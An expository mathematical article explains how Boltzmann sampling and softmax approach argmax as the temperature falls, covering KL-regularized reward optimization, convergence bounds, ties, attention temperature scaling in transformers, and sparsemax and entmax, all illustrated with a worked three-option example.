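# The zero-temperature limit of Boltzmann sampling: how softmax becomes argmax

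## What is Boltzmann sampling, and what does its temperature control?

Boltzmann sampling chooses randomly among options, with higher rewards making an option more likely. The temperature controls how strongly reward affects the choice. At a very high temperature, reward has almost no effect. As the temperature falls towards zero, the choice usually settles on the option with the highest reward. The rule began in nineteenth-century physics as a description of how matter spreads over its possible energy states. Economists and psychologists later used it to model human choice, and AI researchers use it to describe the result of training a language model to earn a reward.

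The definition starts from a base distribution, π0, which gives the probability of each option before reward enters the picture. Each option x also has a reward r(x), which is just a number. The inverse temperature β multiplies the reward, and the temperature itself is 1/β. The sampler then picks x with probability

πβ(x) = π0(x) exp(β r(x)) / Zβ, where Zβ = Σ π0(y) exp(β r(y)).

This is the tilted distribution, which reweights the base distribution to favor options with higher reward. The sum Zβ, which physicists call the partition function, runs over all options and makes the probabilities add to one.

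In a small example, option A has reward 10 and base probability 0.001, option B has reward 9 and base probability 0.099, and option C has reward 5 and base probability 0.9. At β = 1, the products π0(x) exp(r(x)) are about 22, 802 and 134. Dividing each by their sum, the partition function (about 958), gives probabilities of 2.3% for A, 83.8% for B and 13.9% for C. Most of the probability has moved from C to B, while A is still unlikely despite having the highest reward, because its base probability is so low.

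With a finite number of options and a uniform base, π0 cancels out of the formula, leaving the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into a list of probabilities. Argmax instead returns the highest-scoring option. In the example, argmax returns A, no matter how rare A is.

### Where the formula comes from

Ludwig Boltzmann wrote down the physical version of the distribution in 1868, and Josiah Willard Gibbs made it standard in a 1902 textbook. It is still named after both men. In physics, the options are states of a system and energy corresponds to negative reward, so a cold system occupies its lowest-energy states.

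The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same form in 1959 from an assumption about choice: the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on the menu. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a compact version of the argument. Suppose the odds of one option over another are some increasing function ψ of the difference in their rewards. With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. Hence ψ(d1) ψ(d2) = ψ(d1 + d2), and the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, exp(βd) with β above zero. Two options alone would not force the exponential, because there would be no third pair of odds to keep consistent. With a base distribution in play, the rule becomes

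πβ(x) / πβ(y) = [π0(x) / π0(y)] × exp(β [r(x) − r(y)]).

Only differences in reward matter here, as Franke and Degen stress in their tutorial *The softmax function*. Adding 100 to every reward does not change the sampling probabilities.

Luce's assumption is known to work poorly when some options are near-duplicates. Pitis imagines a language model with eleven equally good candidate responses, ten of which paraphrase one another. Softmax treats all eleven as separate alternatives, so it gives about 91% of the probability to what is effectively one answer. A base distribution π0 that splits a single share among the ten paraphrases would avoid this, which is one reason to keep π0 in the formula rather than assume it is uniform.

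Softmax can also be derived by adding an independent random error to every score and choosing the option with the highest total. The errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like but lopsided curve. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, show that each option then wins with exactly its softmax probability. Softmax is therefore equivalent to argmax applied to noisy scores. The spread of the errors is proportional to the temperature, so cooling reduces the noise and brings the choice closer to the argmax of the original scores.

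Gao and Pavel credit the word "softmax", which came last, mostly to John Bridle, who worked on neural networks, and explain it as a contraction of "soft" and "argmax". "Soft argmax" would be more exact, since the function approximates the choice of the best option rather than the value of the best reward. The soft maximum, (1/β) log Zβ, approximates that value. It is a single number, about 6.86 in the example at β = 1. Optimization texts sometimes also use "softmax" for a closely related function, log-sum-exp, so it helps to check whether an author means a list of probabilities or a number.

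### The best trade between reward and divergence

None of these histories explains why the tilted distribution turns up whenever someone optimizes a reward while trying to stay near a starting point. For that one needs the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far a distribution q has moved from the base:

KL(q‖π0) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / π0(x)].

It is zero when q equals π0 and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Now consider every distribution q that gives probability only to options the base can produce, and score each one by its expected reward minus a penalty for divergence:

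J(q) = E_q[r] − (1/β) KL(q‖π0).

The tilted distribution gets the highest score, and the proof takes two lines. Taking logarithms in the definition of πβ gives β r(x) = log πβ(x) − log π0(x) + log Zβ. Put this into J(q), and the terms with π0 cancel:

J(q) = (1/β) log Zβ − (1/β) KL(q‖πβ).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q = πβ, so πβ is the unique maximizer and its score is the soft maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this and many other results from the single fact that KL divergence is never negative. The argument also covers infinitely many options as long as Zβ is finite, which an upper bound on the reward guarantees. Dymetman also traces how control theorists, reinforcement-learning researchers and then language-model researchers found the same formula, largely without reading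 one another's work.

The language-model version of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward stands in for people's preferences and π0 is the model before this training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many practical training algorithms only approximate the objective, so a real model may not match πβ.

### Temperature as a price

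The temperature sets the weight of the penalty term. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes the inverse temperature β as setting the exchange rate between information and utility. The penalty subtracts 1/β units of reward for each nat of divergence, which is one unit at β = 1 and a tenth of a unit at β = 10.

In the example, the base produces A one time in a thousand, so always choosing A gives a divergence from the base of log 1000, or 6.91 nats. Always choosing B gives 2.31 nats. At β = 1, subtracting the penalty reduces A's reward from 10 to 3.09 and B's from 9 to 6.69, so B is much better. At β = 10, the penalty per nat is a tenth as large, and the net rewards are 9.31 for A and 8.77 for B, so A is better.

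One can also fix a limit on divergence and derive β from it. Suppose the chooser wants as much expected reward as possible with a divergence of at most K nats. If πβ has a divergence of exactly K nats, it is optimal, because a distribution with more expected reward and no more divergence would have a higher J, and πβ already has the highest. The factor 1/β is then the Lagrange multiplier on the limit, which economists call a shadow price. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) sets up decision-making this way, choosing β so that the agent meets its limit on information. In the example, raising K raises β until K reaches 6.91 nats. From there on, the chooser can pick A every time and the limit no longer binds.

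The tilted distribution can do slightly better than cruder strategies. Choosing B every time gives a reward of 9 at a divergence of 2.31 nats. At the same divergence, the tilted distribution with β of about 1.83 gives an average reward of 9.04, because the gain from getting A about 6% of the time outweighs the loss from getting C about 0.6% of the time. Increasing β from zero traces out all the best available combinations of reward and divergence. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), many training methods aim for this frontier.

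*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) interprets the penalty as the resources an agent uses to think, so a perfectly rational agent is one whose thinking uses none. This is a strong modelling claim, and Ortega and colleagues state openly that it assumes all of an agent's limits can be condensed into one parameter. The mathematics holds without this interpretation. The habit of calling β a "rationality parameter" comes from this line of work, and it helps explain why some arguments about AI safety treat infinite β as unbounded optimization.

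### Why expected reward never falls as β rises

Raising β should buy more reward, and a short calculation shows exactly how much. Write M for the expected reward under πβ. Differentiating the tilted distribution with respect to β gives

dπβ(x)/dβ = πβ(x) [r(x) − M].

Options above the current average gain probability and options below it lose some. Multiply by r(x) and add up over all options, and the result is

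dM/dβ = Σ πβ(x) r(x) [r(x) − M] = Var(r),

where the variance is also under πβ. A variance cannot be negative, so expected reward never falls as β rises. It stands still only if every option the base can produce has the same reward.

In the three-option example the numbers run as follows.

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | Variance of reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
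| 0 | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90.0% | 5.40 | 1.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 44.5% | 54.8% | 6.82 | 4.00 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 83.8% | 13.9% | 8.47 | 1.97 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 92.8% | 0.3% | 9.06 | 0.11 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 40.0% | under 0.1% | 9.60 | 0.24 | 4.40 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 9.996 | 0.004 | 6.86 |

The average reward rises unevenly as β increases. It climbs steeply while the sampler picks mostly C and B, because their rewards are far apart and the variance is large. By β = 2, the sampler picks B more than 90% of the time and the average reward has nearly stopped rising. The best option, A, still has a probability of only 7%, although someone watching only the average reward might well conclude that the sampler had converged. The variance then rises again as A begins to displace B. The speed of this last stage depends on the difference between the top two rewards and on how rare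 the best option was initially.

*BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the divergence of πβ from the base is the integral of t × Var(r) from t = 0 to β, with the variance taken at inverse temperature t. As β increases, divergence therefore grows at the rate β Var(r), while expected reward grows at the rate Var(r). The ratio of reward growth to divergence growth is 1/β, which is the temperature. At β = 10, a small increase in divergence raises expected reward at a rate of 0.1 units per nat.

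Zhou and colleagues also checked the integrals numerically on answers sampled from two language models for mathematics and programming problems. The formulas matched to about one part in a million, as expected, since they are theorems. Their more useful finding is that the shortcut of using the variance at β = 0 for the whole path becomes very inaccurate once β reaches 2. In the three-option example, it is already inaccurate at β = 1, where it predicts an expected reward of 6.85 instead of the true 8.47.

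The "never falls" result holds more generally than the calculus shows. Pitis proves it for agents that make a series of decisions, using only the fact that each policy is best at its own temperature. The proof also works for other convex penalties.

### Units and notation

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, because either change makes the exponent β r(x) ten times larger. If the example's rewards were 100, 90 and 50, the sampler at β = 1 would choose A 99.6% of the time, as in the last row of the table. Pitis calls this a duality between β and reward scale, and concludes that tuning both in an experiment is redundant, since only their product affects the choice.

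The meaning of β varies between papers. Many papers on training language models write the penalty as β KL(q‖π0), which makes their β the temperature, and their solution is proportional to π0(x) exp(r(x)/β). Dymetman uses this convention, as does *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), where the distribution concentrates on the highest reward as β goes to 0. In the notation used here, the same limit is β going to infinity. When their β is exactly zero, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the objective does not involve the base model, whereas for every positive value, however small, the base model still affects the solution.

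Other language-model papers keep β as the inverse temperature. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls it "optimization pressure". *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also uses β this way, and uses the tilted distribution as an alternative to best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n means drawing n options from the base distribution and keeping the one with the highest reward, as in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). It has no β, since n sets the strength of selection. For other methods, the quickest way to tell what β means is to look at the penalty term. If β multiplies the divergence, it is a temperature, and a small β means strong optimization.

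## How fast does a finite choice settle on the best option?

With finitely many options, the odds of missing the best one shrink exponentially as β rises. The β needed depends on the gap Δ between the best reward and the next best, and on the probability m that the base distribution gives to the best option. A larger gap makes the odds shrink faster, while a smaller m means β must be larger before the best option becomes likely.

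### Why the choice converges

Let r* be the highest reward among the options that the base distribution can produce. (An option with base probability zero stays at zero for every β, however good it is.) The maximizers are the options with reward r*, and m is their total base probability. If r* is positive, the numerator and the denominator of the tilted distribution both explode as β grows, which hides the limit. Dividing both by exp(β r*) reveals it:

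πβ(x) = π0(x) exp(−β [r* − r(x)]) / (m + Σ π0(y) exp(−β [r* − r(y)])).

The sum now runs only over options that are not maximizers. Each term has a negative exponent and goes to zero, so the finite sum does too, and the denominator tends to m. The numerator for a non-maximizer also goes to zero, so its probability vanishes. For a maximizer, the exponential equals 1 at every β, so its probability tends to π0(x)/m. If there is a single best option, this limit is 1, which is argmax. If several options tie for best, they keep their base proportions.

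Numerical software uses the same division. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the stable way to compute a log-sum-exp, which is to subtract the largest score first and add it back at the end. Without the subtraction, a reward of 10 at β = 100 gives e^1000, which is too large for double-precision arithmetic because it overflows at about e^710. After the subtraction, the largest exponent is zero.

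### A bound on the odds of missing

The speed comes from the odds of missing, meaning the probability of all the other options divided by the probability of the maximizers. The denominators cancel, leaving

odds of missing = (1/m) Σ π0(y) exp(−β [r* − r(y)]).

Every option in the sum is at least Δ below the top, so each exponential is at most exp(−βΔ). The base probabilities in the sum add up to 1 − m. Hence

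odds of missing ≤ ((1 − m)/m) exp(−βΔ).

The factor (1 − m)/m is simply the odds of missing at β = 0. To push the probability of missing down to ε, the odds must fall to ε/(1 − ε), and solving for β gives

β ≥ (1/Δ) [log((1 − m)/m) + log((1 − ε)/ε)].

The first logarithm grows as the best option becomes rarer, and the second grows as the allowed error rate shrinks. Making the best option ten times rarer adds about 2.3/Δ to the required β, and so does cutting the error rate tenfold. Halving the gap Δ doubles the required β.

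The exponential rate cannot be improved, though the constant in front of it might be. If the second-best options have base probability s, they alone contribute (s/m) exp(−βΔ) to the odds, so the odds are at least that large.

### The three-option example

In the earlier example, A has reward 10 and base probability 0.001, B has 9 and 0.099, and C has 5 and 0.9. Here m = 0.001 and Δ = 1, and the exact odds against A are 99 exp(−β) + 900 exp(−5β).

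| β | Odds against A | Bound on those odds | Probability of A | Probability guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5 | 367.5 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 4.93 | 49.7 | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.667 | 6.73 | 60.0% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.045 | 99.6% | 95.7% |
| 11.5 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

From β = 3 onwards the bound is about ten times too high, because it treats C as if its reward were 9, the same as B's. C has 90% of the base probability, but its reward is five units below A's, so its probability is already close to zero by β = 2. For a 99% chance of A, the bound gives a β of about 11.5, whereas 9.2 is enough. The difference, about 2.3, is log(999/99) and comes from overstating C's reward.

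C is the most likely option until β reaches about 0.55. B is then the most likely until β = ln 99, or about 4.6, where A and B each have a probability of one half. A reaches 99% at twice that value, when β is about 9.2.

B rises and then falls because, as the previous section showed, an option gains probability only while its reward is above the current average. (*Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the matrix form of the derivative behind this, which covers changes in any of the scores.) Since the average never falls, an option that has started to lose probability never recovers. B starts well above the average of 5.40 and gains probability as C loses it. The average reaches 9 at β = ln(3600)/5, about 1.64, where B peaks at 93.9%. By then C has only 1.2% left, so B has little more to gain from it, and A's later gains come mostly from B. The odds of A over B grow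 by a factor of e with every unit of β, even while both are rising.

### The soft maximum converges more slowly

The partition function gives similar bounds on the soft maximum, (1/β) log Zβ. Zβ is an average of exp(β r) under the base distribution, so it cannot exceed exp(β r*). It is also at least m exp(β r*), the maximizers' share. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

r* − (1/β) log(1/m) ≤ (1/β) log Zβ ≤ r*.

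The soft maximum therefore converges to r*, but only at rate 1/β. In the example, it is 9.31 at β = 10, although the sampler already chooses A 99.6% of the time. At β = 100 it is still only 9.93, although the probability of missing A is about 4 in 10^42. Convergence is this slow because the soft maximum subtracts the divergence penalty. Choosing A every time requires a divergence of 6.91 nats, and the penalty for that divergence falls only as 1/β.

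Many texts define the soft maximum without a base distribution. Gao and Pavel sum the n exponentials instead of averaging them, so their log-sum-exp equals the uniform-base soft maximum plus (log n)/β. It lies between r* and r* + (log n)/β and approaches r* from above. With a single best option, it exceeds r* by only (1/β) log(1 + odds of missing), which is exponentially small in β.

*K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez, 2026) shows both behaviors in a clustering problem. K-means assigns each data point to the nearest of k centers, and the paper softens this into a softmax over negative squared distances. In the worst case, when all the centers coincide, the softened objective is off by the temperature times log k for every data point. If each point has a clear nearest center, the error is exponentially small.

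The bounds also give a guarantee that does not depend on the gap. Because divergence is never negative, expected reward is at least the soft maximum, and so falls short of r* by at most (1/β) log(1/m). In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ϵ-Optimality*, Braun and Ortega (2014) similarly connect the tilted distribution to "good enough" choice, in which a decision maker accepts any action within ε of the best. They find that the connection holds even in an adversarial environment.

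When two options nearly tie, a sampler can earn nearly the best reward at a much lower β than it needs to settle on the best option. Suppose B's reward were 9.999. Getting A to 99% would then take a β of about 9,200. At β = 10, the sampler would still choose B about 99% of the time, but it would lose only about 0.001 in expected reward. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, prove a matching result for a uniform base. The β needed to eliminate everything below the top two depends on the gap between first and third place, however close the first two are. The top two then split the probability according to the small difference between them.

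### When the number of options grows

With n equally likely options and a single best one, m is 1/n and the starting odds (1 − m)/m are n − 1. The bound becomes (n − 1) exp(−βΔ), and for an error of at most ε Hu and colleagues get the sufficient condition

β ≥ [log(n − 1) + log(1/ε)] / Δ.

For a gap of 1 and an error of 1%, a thousand options need a β of about 11.5 and a million need about 18.4, so a thousandfold increase in the number of options adds only 6.9 to the required β. But if β stays fixed at 10 and all the losing options sit exactly one unit below the best, the best option's probability falls from 95.7% against a thousand rivals to 2.2% against a million, and it approaches zero as the number of rivals grows.

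*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) proves almost the same bound from the ratio of each loser's probability to the winner's. The paper uses it to study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. A denoiser that fits its training set perfectly outputs a softmax-weighted average of the training images, with the noise level acting as the temperature. At low noise the average collapses onto a single training image, which is one way to describe memorization. The paper points out that the log n is unavoidable only in the worst case, where all the losers are equally close to the top. If most of them are far below it, a smaller β should be enough, as with C in the example.

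### What attention research finds about β and context length

The largest practical test of this logarithm is attention, the part of a transformer language model that sets how much each token (a word or piece of a word) in the context contributes to the next computation. Attention applies a softmax to n scores, one for each token in the context, and uses the results as weights in an average. The formula is the same as for sampling with a uniform base, although attention does not sample. As contexts grow, a fixed β spreads the weight over more irrelevant tokens.

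Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, isolates this effect with the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. The task is to say whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand, so the options are pairs of table cards. Mohsenvand set the layer's weights by hand to rule out learning errors and tested 1,200 deals at each table size. The layer began to make mistakes at 48 cards when β was tuned for 8, and at 256 cards when β was tuned for 32. Setting β = log(2P)/Δ, where P is the number of pairs, keeps the combined weight of all the wrong pairs to at most half the weight of one right pair. With this rule, the layer answered correctly on every deal up to 364 cards. Between 8 and 364 cards, P rises from 28 to 66,066, but β only has to rise from about 2.7 to 7.9.

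The same problem appears in trained networks. In another of Mohsenvand's tests, a network learned to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16, but its accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. With the same weights evaluated at zero temperature, accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size, so the network had learned the right comparisons and the soft readout caused the errors. Other networks on this task learned scores that were off by a few thousandths of the priority range. These errors made no difference among 16 items but often decided the winner among thousands. Cooling cannot fix them, because a sampler at zero temperature picks the highest score even when that score is wrong.

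*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find documents in contexts of a million tokens to the same dispersion. The remedies it considers include multiplying the scores by log n, which raises β, and keeping only a shortlist of promising documents, which lowers n. *SharpDraft* (2026) studies how a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check produces worse drafts over long generations. It separates the growing number of tokens, corresponding to n, from changes in the contrast between the top scores and the rest, corresponding to Δ. Its remedy also scales up the scores.

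Published rules for β range from √(log n) through log n to (log n)², so log n is not a universal rule. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the differences by counting how many options score close to the best. Let N(t) be the number of options within t of the best score, including the best itself, and let Λ be the largest value of log N(t)/t over all t > 0. When β is far above Λ, the best option takes nearly all the weight, and an inequality in their proof implies that its share is at least 1 − Λ/β. When β is far below Λ, the difference between the top two weights vanishes. If every rival is Δ below the top, then Λ = (log n)/Δ, which gives the logarithmic rule.

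Their count also works for unequal base probabilities. If A's base probability in the three-option example is one unit, then 100 units lie within 1 of the top reward and 1,000 lie within 5. The ratios are log(100)/1 ≈ 4.6 and log(1000)/5 ≈ 1.4. Λ is the larger ratio, and it almost exactly matches the β at which A overtakes B. C has no effect on Λ, even though it has nine-tenths of the base probability.

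Hayase and Karakida then looked for the best power of log n for scaling β in real models. For Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model from Alibaba, predictions on texts longer than its training window were best with a power of 2 to 2.5. In a much smaller GPT model with 124 million parameters, which learned its own β at each position during training, the best fit was between about 0.35 and 0.5. The power estimated from the attention scores alone was also above 1 in all four Qwen conditions and below 1 in all four GPT conditions. A single rule for all models therefore looks unlikely, although the Qwen estimates rest on only nine documents. The theory takes the scores as given, so it cannot yet predict the right power for a new model.

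β may even have to grow as a power of n itself. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, model the tokens as random points on a sphere in d dimensions, scored by how closely they align with a fixed direction. Adding points brings the best ones closer together, and the typical gap at the top shrinks as n^(−2/(d−1)). To single out the winner, β must grow faster than the inverse of that gap, n^(2/(d−1)). In three dimensions, this means that β must more than keep pace with the context length. In 129 dimensions the threshold rises by only about 11% when the context grows from a thousand tokens to a million. When β grows exactly at this rate, a handful of the nearest points share the weight in random proportions. Bruno and colleagues see the different scaling laws as the result of different score geometries, which fits Hayase and Karakida's account. Shrinking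 gaps are also why convergence is slower for continuous options.

Designers of attention usually want to stop near the threshold rather than settle on the single best option, because a layer that has fully converged to argmax puts all its attention weight on one token in the context.

### Rules that reach argmax at a finite temperature

Softmax never quite gets to argmax. An exponential is always positive, so every option the base can produce keeps some probability at every positive temperature. Martins and Astudillo proposed an alternative, sparsemax, in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). It treats the scores as a point in space and returns the nearest point that is a valid probability distribution. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) gives the explicit formula. With scores βr(x), it is

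p(x) = max(0, β r(x) − τ),

where the threshold τ makes the probabilities add to one. Options with scores below τ get exactly zero.

For the example's rewards of 10, 9 and 5, with a uniform base because sparsemax doesn't use π0, softmax at β = 0.5 gives the options 59%, 36% and 5%, while sparsemax gives them 75%, 25% and 0%. At β = 1, softmax gives A 73% and sparsemax gives it 100%. In general, sparsemax puts all the probability on the best option as soon as βΔ reaches 1. This is because the best option has probability 1 only if τ is one less than its score, and the others then get zero only if their scores are at least one below the top score.

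This condition does not depend on the number of options. With a million options and a gap of 1, softmax may need a β of 18.4 for 99% reliability, while sparsemax is exact at β = 1.

The difference comes from the penalty. Softmax maximizes expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. As an option's probability approaches zero, the entropy gained per unit of added probability grows without limit, so softmax gives even a terrible option some probability. *SparseMAP* (2018) describes sparsemax as the same maximization with a squared penalty in place of the entropy. The squared penalty has a finite slope at zero, so sparsemax gives a sufficiently bad option zero probability.

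Entmax is a family of rules with a parameter α that includes softmax (α = 1) and sparsemax (α = 2). Felix Arredondo and colleagues cite a general result that, for α above 1, the output is exactly argmax once the gap between the top two scores reaches 1/(α − 1). In terms of rewards, the condition is β ≥ 1/((α − 1)Δ), so the example needs β of at least 2 when α = 1.5. As α falls towards 1, where entmax becomes softmax, the required β goes to infinity.

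Entmax with α = 1.5 recovers ordinary K-means exactly at a positive temperature, including every step of the standard algorithm as long as each point keeps a clear nearest center. Experiments on sixteen datasets, with more than 12,000 runs testing the step-by-step claim, found no violations. Softmax assignments stay soft in a wider band around the boundaries between clusters. With three clusters and a tolerance of one in a million, that band is about seven times as wide as entmax's.

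Selecting one option exactly makes training harder. *SparseMAP* explains that argmax works badly inside a neural network because it is piecewise constant. Small changes in the scores usually leave the output unchanged, so the gradient gives no information about how to improve them. Sparsemax and entmax have the same problem once a single option holds all the probability. For softmax, the gradient shrinks exponentially as βΔ grows but never reaches zero.

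## What happens when several options tie for best?

When several options share the highest reward, lowering the temperature to zero makes the probability of every other option fall to zero and leaves the tied options in the proportions they had in the base distribution. If one of them started out 99 times as likely as another, it is still 99 times as likely at zero temperature. Ties are common in language-model training, where the reward often records only whether an answer is correct, so this rule affects how varied a trained model's answers can be.

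### Why tied options keep their base ratio

As the previous section showed, each maximizer's probability tends to π0(x)/m and every other option's tends to zero. This limit, π∞, is the conditioned base distribution, meaning π0 restricted to the maximizers and rescaled to add to one. The ratio between tied options' probabilities is the same at every β because their rewards are equal. A quantilizer, an agent that samples from the best fraction q of its base distribution, has the same distribution as π∞ when q = m. If B's reward in the three-option example rises to 10, matching A's, then A and B are tied with base probabilities of 0.001 and 0.099, so m is 0.1 and the limit gives A 1% and B 99%.

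Among all distributions that choose only maximizers, π∞ is the closest to the base. On the maximizers, π0(x) equals m π∞(x). Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any such distribution q,

KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖π∞) + log(1/m).

The first term on the right is zero only when q is π∞, so the lowest possible divergence is log(1/m), which is 2.30 nats in the example. Always choosing B gives a divergence of 2.31 nats, an even split between A and B gives 3.92, and always choosing A gives 6.91. All four strategies give a reward of exactly 10. Dymetman gives this proof for right-or-wrong rewards in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, and the same proof works for any reward where several options tie for the maximum.

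With no divergence penalty, the four strategies are equally good. With a penalty of 1/β per nat, π∞ beats the even split by 1.61/β. This advantage shrinks towards zero as β grows, but it stays positive. Dymetman points out that we preserve the ranking of two strategies only if we compare them before taking the limit.

### Two published limits that need correcting

As β goes to infinity, the tilted distribution becomes uniform over the maximizers only if the base gives them all the same probability. Ortega and colleagues allow an arbitrary base but state the uniform limit without this condition. In the example, a uniform limit would give A and B 50% each, but their formula keeps the ratio at 1 to 99 for every β. Their limit at β = −∞, where the sampler picks only from the options with the lowest reward, needs the same correction.

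The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) use softmax without a base distribution and state a different limit, in which the tied option with the lowest index gets all the probability. The proof that follows contradicts this by correctly showing that two equal scores end up with one half each. The notes also prove that softmax never gives a higher score a lower probability, so equal scores must have equal probabilities. Their limit is right whenever the best score is unique. For ties, *PENCIL* (2025) proves the correct result for a uniform base, which is that each of k tied options gets 1/k. Programs that compute an argmax often break ties by choosing the lowest index, but softmax does not follow that convention.

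### Near-ties and the order of limits

Even a tiny difference in reward breaks a tie as β grows. If A's reward exceeds B's by δ, the ratio of A's probability to B's is the base ratio times exp(βδ). The difference has little effect while β is much smaller than 1/δ, but once β is much larger than 1/δ, A gets almost all of the probability the two share. The table gives the probability of A when B's reward is 10 and A's is 10, 10.001 or 9.999.

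| β | A and B tie | A ahead by 0.001 | A behind by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 4,595 | 1.0% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 9,190 | 1.0% | 99% | 0.0001% |

At β = 2, the sampler has already eliminated C and appears to have converged to a tie in all three cases. Once β is in the thousands, A has nearly all the probability, remains tied or has almost none, depending on the case.

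The result depends on the order of the two limits. Letting δ shrink to zero first and then raising β gives the base ratio of 1 to 99. Raising β first, with any positive δ, gives A all the probability, and A keeps it however small δ then becomes. If δ shrinks in proportion to 1/β, so that βδ stays at some constant c, the ratio settles at e^c times the base ratio, which can be any positive number. The zero-temperature limit is a discontinuous function of the rewards, so an arbitrarily small error in measuring them can move all the probability from one option to another. At a finite β, though, reward differences much smaller than 1/β barely affect the probabilities.

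Hu and colleagues' result implies that, with a uniform base, the better of two near-tied leaders gets a share close to 1/(1 + exp(−βδ)). Buchanan and colleagues prove that, for a leading group of any size, softmax over all the options approaches softmax over the group alone. The convergence is exponential, at a rate set by the gap between the top score and the best score outside the group.

A better but rarer option overtakes a worse but more common one at β = ln(r)/δ, where r is the ratio of the common option's base probability to the rare one's and δ is the difference in their rewards. In the original example, A overtook B at β = ln 99. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* by training a policy over 100 options with two reward peaks. Under the base, the peak with reward 0.75 was about 6.7 times as likely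 as the peak with reward 1, so the crossover should be at β ≈ 7.6. The trained policy favored the more common peak at β = 6.7 and the better one at β = 10.

### Listing an option twice

A uniform base gives every listed option equal weight, so the result depends on how someone writes the list. If A and B tie for best and each appears once, each gets half the probability in the zero-temperature limit. If A appears a second time under another name, it gets two thirds in total. Lowering the temperature doesn't change this, because the copies tie with each other and with B at every temperature. In Pitis's example of eleven equally good responses, ten of them paraphrases of one another, the paraphrases together keep 91% of the probability even in the limit.

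Duplicates have less effect when there is no tie. If A scores strictly higher than B by a gap Δ, listing B k times adds at most (log k)/Δ to the β needed for a given reliability, and A's probability still approaches 1 as β → ∞.

Dividing an option's base probability among its sub-options avoids the problem, as it did for the paraphrases. Ortega and colleagues show that the partition function then stays the same, so the other options keep their probabilities. Their result also covers sub-options with different rewards, provided that the original option's reward is the soft maximum of theirs. This requires deciding which differences count before choosing the base, such as whether two differently worded proofs are two options or one.

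### What right-or-wrong rewards converge to

The plainest source of ties is a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. All correct answers are then maximizers, Δ is 1, and m is the base model's chance of answering correctly. The earlier bound on the odds of missing becomes an equality:

probability of a correct answer = m e^β / (1 − m + m e^β).

To be right 90% of the time, the sampler needs a β of about 4.4 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 2.2 if it is right half the time. Because the same β gives different rates of correct answers for weak and strong base models, Dymetman suggests specifying the desired rate instead of β.

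As β grows, the probability that the tilted distribution πβ gives each answer converges to its probability under π∞. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers, also goes to zero. Here it equals the probability of a wrong answer, because each correct answer falls short of its limit by the same fraction. KL(π∞‖πβ), usually called the forward KL, equals log(1 + odds of a wrong answer), so it shrinks exponentially to zero as β grows.

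The reverse KL, KL(πβ‖π∞), is infinite at every finite β. It sums a term for each answer that contains the logarithm of πβ divided by π∞. A wrong answer has positive probability under πβ and zero under π∞, so its term is infinite. The reverse KL is therefore infinite whether the sampler is wrong once in a billion draws or half the time. Dymetman shows that all of these results, including the infinite reverse KL, extend to any bounded reward that reaches its maximum.

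Language models give some probability to every possible string, so KL(model‖π∞) is always infinite and cannot show which of two models is closer to π∞. KL(π∞‖model) is finite and could serve as an objective for training a model directly towards π∞, but this requires samples from π∞ or a distribution close to it.

### A diverse limit and a policy that cannot reach it

The argument so far assumes that the sampler can represent any distribution. If a real model cannot represent π∞, a larger β can make it less diverse. Dymetman illustrates this with five options, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from π∞. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer, so its distance from π∞ is 0.54. If these were the only two policies available, the objective would favor the more diverse one until β reached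 about 15.6. Above that, the other policy's five extra points of accuracy would outweigh the difference in divergence.

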